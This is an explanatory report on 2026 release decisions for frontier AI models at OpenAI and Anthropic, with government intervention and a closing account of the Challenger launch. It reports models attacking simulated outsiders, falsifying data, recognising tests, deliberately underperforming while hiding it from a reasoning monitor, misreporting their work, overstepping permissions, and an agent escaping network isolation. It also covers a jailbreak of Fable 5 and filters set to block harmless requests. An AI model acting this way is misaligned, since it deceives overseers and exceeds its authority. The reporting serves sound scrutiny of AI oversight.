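### Why OpenAI considered Astra safe enough

To test whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

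Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never defeated a fully hardened target. A company that wanted a lower rating could have relied on that failure. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release.

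Those safeguards had to protect against criminals using Astra to attack others and against Astra doing something harmful that nobody had asked for.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to trick it, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | About one in twelve still got past this layer |
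| Automatic checks that block dangerous answers | Four outside companies found no way round the safeguards that was serious enough to count | OpenAI's own testers found new ways round them, which it then had to address |
| Advanced hacking functions for vetted defenders only | Astra completed 92% of attack-writing tasks with vetted access and 2.4% without it | A criminal might take over a vetted user's account |
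| Better behaviour by the model itself | 34 serious warnings in 54,218 simulated staff tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra showed signs of recognising a test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | The monitor can pause or end a task | Harm may occur before it reacts, and it cannot pause some requests sent by other companies' software |

Serious warnings were rare, at about 0.06% of tasks, but a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 of them. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the rate for customers could be higher or lower.

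The safeguards in the table were less varied than they look. The monitor reads Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI also used that reasoning to decide whether Astra had misbehaved in the simulated tasks. If the reasoning didn't reveal a problem, both safeguards could miss it. Heron's review had the same weakness when all four reviewers relied on one test report.

OpenAI revealed very little about who made the decision. It wrote in the system card that an internal report on the safeguards "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that they were sufficient. The sentence does not name anyone, describe the recommendation or mention any dissent. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

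OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A first stage of a few days gives defenders a small head start but leaves little time to learn from mistakes before the next group gets access. OpenAI also kept limits on advanced hacking functions for most users, which probably reduced the risk more than the staged release did.

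OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release Astra quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative and said Astra was better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Even so, OpenAI waited four weeks after its first warning about the Critical level before launching Astra, and accepted that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

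### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, gave OpenAI findings on Astra in time for the launch. The institute ran Astra through simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, in which the model seemed to have been given internet access by accident, to see whether it would stay within the test or attack outsiders to get the result.

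In 60 of 499 simulations, or 12%, Astra went outside the test. When the testers made it clearer that the internet was off limits, it did so in only 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies. Nobody was harmed, because the outside systems were simulated too.

OpenAI had run a similar test after the Hugging Face break-in, placing tempting but forbidden targets next to very hard tasks. Astra never attacked the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the trials. The institute's different test showed that the problem remained, although OpenAI's results alone suggested it was solved. The main advantage of having outsiders design some of the tests is that they can find problems the developer's own tests miss.

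The institute's result is hard to interpret, however, because Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the danger would be much smaller. But models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they caused incidents. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra.

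Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-4o only after its launch, also tested Astra before release. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days, however, and about half of the samples at the highest setting contained a remark that Astra might be in a test, so Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

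The testers also looked at how easily people could supervise Astra. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring systems check it for signs of trouble. Monitoring works less well if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or can control what it writes. The institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without written reasoning, up from about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for its predecessor.

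The institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could escape monitoring. In one of OpenAI's own tests, staff told Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed the decline in monitoring among the most important facts about the release. The company argued that the model's good behaviour was the main protection and monitoring only an extra layer, so the improvement in behaviour justified releasing it. The argument's weakness is that people need to observe a model reliably to know that its behaviour has improved.

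Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain the limits of its behavioural tests more fully. It added that the absence of failures in the tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The correction was sensible, but anyone who relied on the card to decide whether to use Astra in the first week had read a more confident version.

There was still a reasonable case for the release. Holding Astra back would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved worse in nearly every comparison. But Astra was far more capable, so each failure could do more damage. If a new model oversteps half as often as the old one but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%. OpenAI measured how often the models overstepped much more precisely than how much harm they did each time.

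### GPT-6.1 Astra fails

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

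Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was less truthful than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The model had improved in other ways. It was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up too early. Jain said the company had to balance between a model that exceeds its authority and one that becomes too passive when it meets an obstacle. For example, an agent asked to repair a program may need a database that it has no permission to open. A passive agent stops at once, even if there is a permitted way round the problem, while an overeager one breaks into the database. Training that rewards finished repairs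 can easily encourage breaking in, because it gets the program repaired.

Dishonesty makes this much worse. A customer who learns that the agent opened the database can object and limit the damage, but a false report of the work gives them no reason to check. Either fault would have been a serious concern in a model meant to work alone, and together they were a good reason to cancel the release.

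The decision also suggests that OpenAI kept its promise, made after the flattering GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Users in a trial might well have liked a model that was better at finishing tasks, just as they had liked the flattering update.

OpenAI cancelled this version but kept its base model, which it planned to give more reinforcement learning and use for later members of the GPT-6 family. Jain said the company would also investigate every stage of development, particularly whether its training environments had rewarded the right behaviour. The investigation could prevent the fault from returning, whereas more training aimed only at the failed tests might teach a model to pass them without making it more honest.

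### The day before the conference

The news came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, a highly visible time to admit that its newest model had failed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the company was expected to make several announcements there, though it was unclear whether a new version of Astra would be among them.

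Manton Reece, a software developer, guessed in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026) that OpenAI had coordinated the timing of the Journal's article so that nobody would expect the model at the conference. He had no inside knowledge, but Jain had given the Journal an interview, so the company was clearly prepared to explain itself. Even if Reece is right, coordinating the announcement doesn't cast doubt on OpenAI's reasons for the decision.

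Reece also expected the news to disappoint some developers who had left for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 because of its price and quality. One customer's opinion can't show how many people OpenAI lost, but it illustrates the commercial risk that developers who wanted a better agent could buy one elsewhere in the meantime.

Investors had already disagreed about this kind of caution in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relayed a report that some Anthropic investors wanted the company's chief executive to tone down his warnings about AI, while another investor found them credible. These remarks are only a rough guide to what OpenAI's backers thought of the cancellation, because they concern a rival and came before the decision.

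The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and the company had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had advertised more than 20 launches for the conference, which went ahead under scrutiny over safety. One of the new products was dots, a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

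OpenAI had needed to prepare a fallback model for the GPT-4o launch, but in September 2026 customers were already using one. Having a fallback already in use makes it much easier to refuse a release, and other companies could gain the same advantage by never planning an event around a single model. It also means the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its only new model failed while a competitor was clearly ahead.

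### Whether OpenAI should hold the decision

The cancellation is good evidence that a company's own review can stop a launch, and it counts against the view that companies always find a reason to release their models. OpenAI had a planned release date and a strong rival, but it withheld a model that would probably have sold well. It did so because of faults that no law specifically required it to treat as disqualifying.

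OpenAI could also absorb the consequences of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision no one else could have made. If the company had judged the same results acceptable, users would have received the model in October. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra and found it worse. That test is useful but limited, because a model slightly better than its predecessor would pass even if the predecessor was not safe enough. OpenAI had defended GPT-6 Astra with similar comparisons to GPT-5.6 Sol.

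Other events in September made it harder to leave the matter to OpenAI alone. In the week before the cancellation, another agent got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. GPT-6.1 was not involved, but the isolation that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening had failed again. 鲍 reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system noticed this within 15 minutes and that the company paused training of its most capable models until it could be confident in the safeguards.

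On the day of the cancellation, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safety guarantees. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and unauthorised access to an Australian government health system, which OpenAI allegedly disclosed only months later. His request was part of a June lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT harmed children. In Congress, lawmakers were working on a bill for an AI "kill switch", according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

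A kill switch could limit the damage from a model that had already escaped control, while Uthmeier's order would require outside approval before the company built its next model. Neither proposal deals directly with a model that is finished and awaiting release, as GPT-6 Astra was in late August. An outsider would need power over the launch to do that.

An outside body with the power to delay a launch might have approved GPT-6 Astra anyway, because the model behaved better than its predecessor, had unusually strong safeguards, and could help defenders find flaws before criminals did. But it could have waited for the UK institute to establish whether Astra had attacked outsiders only because it recognized that they were simulated. The institute could tell OpenAI that the question was still open, but it had no power to delay the launch until the question was answered.

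## Anthropic's held-back models and the government order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, less than three months before Astra's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The UK institute had no such power. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. It had previously chosen to hold back models, but it had also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

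### Models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company was worried about the pace of the field and did not want to speed it up by demonstrating new abilities. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

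ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude followed in March 2023, so outsiders can confirm the order of events. They will find it harder to confirm how good Anthropic's 2022 model was, because the evidence comes from Anthropic. If the model was ready to sell, the company gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but it gave up much less if the model still needed months of work.

The second case came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find flaws in their software before attackers did. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's job includes approving such decisions.

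OpenAI's results give some outside support for Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview. In late June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* used that model as a standard of comparison and reported that Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while writing about a third as much text. On this test, then, the defenders' head start over users of other models lasted less than three months.

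By then Anthropic had released a successor in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which launched on 9 June and share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for general use. Automatic filters on Fable 5 block requests that look like hacking, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

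### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each capability threshold to required safeguards. Many people took this to mean Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described it as a pledge to stop building models the company could not control.

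Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time the trials finish.

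The second reason was that US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had said that meeting a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

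Critics replied that the promise mattered most when competitors would not stop. They argued that outsiders cannot rely on a promise that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes hard to keep, and that some people had relied on this one when deciding where to work. The policy's defenders said Anthropic had always expected to revise it and that the original plan depended on governments turning such rules into law.

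Anthropic's argument about ambiguous tests is weaker than its argument about collective action. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic itself had applied stricter safeguards in such cases.

The timing of several revisions also makes the policy hard to judge from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third-level security standard had to stop, the same month it first put that level of safeguards into effect. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgments. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later. On 26 May, it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, two weeks before releasing Fable 5.

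Anthropic called the first of these changes minor and said the last made the threshold fit the danger better. Both claims may be true, but when a company changes a rule shortly before applying it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or removed an obstacle.

Since February, Anthropic has relied more on Risk Reports to show that its decisions are sound, so errors in them matter more. In November 2026, about three months after the August report, METR found that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. Executives, directors and trustees all use these reports, and an estimate that is too low could make a model seem further from the research threshold than it is. The finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

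### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order directed federal agencies to create a framework under which companies could voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. It said that nothing in the section on this framework authorised compulsory licensing or advance approval of AI models.

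Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official told Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone.

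The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

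Officials might reasonably have been alarmed, since Anthropic had described the underlying model as too good at hacking for general release without strong protection. But Anthropic tested the finding on weaker models and reported that many could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the same models.

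The people who could stop the release apparently knew less about it than those who had tested the model. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper from the think tank Third Way, says that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. They could have quickly learned how the new finding compared with earlier ones by calling the government's own testers, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

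Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so a ban based on nationality would have left part of the danger in place even if Anthropic could have applied it exactly.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough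 to help an attacker.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so part of this was already under way.

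Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. A technique that let any user plan attacks on power grids with a single prompt would score high on all four if people were already sharing it online. Officials could have compared the report against an agreed scale before sending the June letter, though the scale would not have prevented the letter.

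### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI said only that it had shared the companies' participation with the government.

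Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term practice. It objected that the process keeps the best tools from developers and cyber defenders. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch.

Safety concerns supported starting with a small release. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest hacking model so far, although it had not produced a complete working attack in tests on two browsers. OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. It is therefore unclear how cautious the company would have been without the request, though Altman's remark suggests that the first phase would have been much larger.

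According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days, far less than the 30 days of early access the executive order allowed. But even without a government threat, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best models on 12 June.

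### Who should be able to stop a release

Sexton argues that the government should review the most powerful models before release, as it does with medicines and nuclear technology, and block those that fail. Testing is currently voluntary, so companies can withdraw at any time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that runs the tests, has a budget of only $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

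He considers two ways to organise the review. CAISI could make the decision itself, which would give it easy access to classified information, but government agencies can take years to make decisions, while AI companies release new models every few months. Putting the power in the executive branch would also make it easier for a president to interfere. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors. They might be quicker and less political, but the AI companies would pay them, so they would have a reason to approve their clients' models.

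The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would use such auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. As Sexton points out, the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should reach the public. The burden of proof would stay with whoever wanted to stop a release. The bill would also leave the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, whose department sent the June letter.

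Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, agrees that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the administration gained control over releases without explicit authority from Congress and used that control in near-total secrecy. He imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a real one if the rules and reasons are secret.

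The Defense Department had already been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sexton asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had abilities similar to Fable 5's. Officials may have seen classified evidence that set Fable 5 apart. They also later limited GPT-5.6, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not their only aim. There is no proof of a political motive, but the administration gave the public little reason to rule one out, because it did not explain its decision even after lifting the controls.

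Concern about this power crosses party lines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order in effect created an involuntary system of advance approval. The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing, fears that a government with coercive power could hold models hostage to win political concessions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to an arbitrary system that acted after the release, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a better process.

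Anthropic had just lost its two best models to government action, but it still supported a legal power to block releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A law could meet much of the criticism by requiring the government to publish its reasons, limiting how long an order lasts, and letting the company appeal to a court. Conner also wants Congress to be able to overturn an order. Some evidence about hacking would have to stay secret from the public, but a judge could see it.

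None of this was in place by the autumn. The administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it, so a company preparing a release could not be sure what the government would ask for. Heron's reviewers could run the tests officials wanted a month before launch if they knew about them, but without published rules they might not find out until a letter arrived.

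### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slower progress and stronger safety measures. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California.

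Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs regard these exchanges as an illegal agreement between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The four companies did not immediately comment.

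Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety matters. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin its own work.

The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of one. Four executives can each believe that AI is advancing too fast without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they had private messages in which the companies agreed on release dates or limits on training. Altman's remark could help either side, since he may have meant that OpenAI would improve safety by itself or that the companies could start cooperating without permission.

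Even a weak lawsuit can affect a release review. Suppose Heron's security chief finds a flaw that probably exists in a competitor's model too. She might want to call her counterpart there and suggest that both companies delay their launches by two weeks to fix it. After September, a lawyer would probably tell her to share the flaw's technical details but not to discuss launch dates. A clear waiver could let companies discuss launch dates when the danger is serious, while still forbidding them to use safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

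The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI. The plaintiffs also accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. OpenAI did this ten days after the suit when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

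## The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. A senior NASA engineer said he would not recommend a launch over the company's objection, which gave Thiokol more power than the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra had. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection.

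The main source is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which draws on documents and on testimony from most of the people involved.

### Why cold mattered

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into place to seal the gap between the metal parts, and the second ring was a backup.

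A 1977 test showed that the joint bent open under pressure, widening the gap just when the ring had to fill it. The ring could fill the widening gap only if it sprang back quickly, but cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

Thiokol measured the effect in 1985 by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. The joint had much less time to seal. Thiokol expected the backup ring to seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but thought it had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds. NASA had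 accepted in 1982 that the backup might fail and listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

The O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch. They were at about 31°F, just below freezing, on the morning Challenger flew.

### The recommendation and NASA's challenge

NASA's written launch procedure was careful. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and the certificates passed up through three levels of NASA management to a final Flight Readiness Review. That review cleared Challenger on 15 January. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork.

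Crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA aimed for the next morning. When Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast, they arranged a call with NASA. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time they suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters. The deputy manager of its shuttle office understood the suggestion as a recommendation to delay and wanted to alert senior officials. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not alert them.

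A larger teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Thirty-four people from Marshall and Thiokol took part, but nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone fairly objected that hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which showed that cold was not the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had left far more soot behind the ring, and much blacker soot.

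George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. He later explained that he was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He acknowledged saying something like NASA might then have to wait until April, but did not believe the people in Utah had heard it.

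Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, first stood by his engineers and declined to recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes to discuss the matter privately.

### Thiokol changes its answer

The private discussion took half an hour. Boisjoly later said that Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they felt nobody was listening.

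Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. They had technical reasons. In tests, an O-ring had still sealed after staff cut away more than twice as much rubber as hot gas had ever removed from this type of joint in flight. The managers also expected the backup ring to hold if the first one failed, although NASA had stopped counting on that three years earlier.

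At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy testified that he did not know what had happened in the private discussion, so he may have taken the silence for agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had kept arguing with NASA staff there while his colleagues were off the line. He told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

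### Proving that the launch was unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had reversed, though Boisjoly had felt the change during the call.

The change mattered because nobody could prove either side's case. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a test device, not a real joint. The coldest motor test he knew of was at 40°F. Under the usual rule, this gap in the evidence would have stopped the launch, just as an incomplete test report would stop Heron's release if its makers had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's managers thought they were following a different rule, which let the launch go ahead despite the gap.

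Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and said everyone had been free to speak. NASA's managers were right to question the weak argument against launching, but they mistakenly treated its weakness as evidence that launching was safe.

By the next morning, ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not understand this as a request to stop, and Rockwell's vice president of engineering later agreed that he had never used the words "no-go". The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and determined that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

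### The officials who did not know

Aldrich was one of the officials who could have stopped the launch. Mulloy and Reinartz called him at about 11:30 p.m. to warn that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told the director of Marshall, who had no formal part in the launch decision, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved.

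Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the dispute concerned one component, that his level of management had settled it, and that the launch broke no written limit. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, replied that if he had just had a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster near its lower end, compared with 25°F on the left one. The team did not report this warning sign because NASA had no launch rule for surface temperature. The right booster later failed at the joint between its two lower segments.

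Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but the commission also thought a launch that day would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

### The schedule and the contract

NASA had promised routine, economical spaceflight. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have flown even the 15. Two spacecraft bound for Jupiter had to launch in May or early June 1986, otherwise they would have to wait a year. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, also concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure.

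Challenger's launch had already slipped several times before the crosswinds delayed it again. There were rumours that politicians wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address, but the commission found no evidence of outside pressure.

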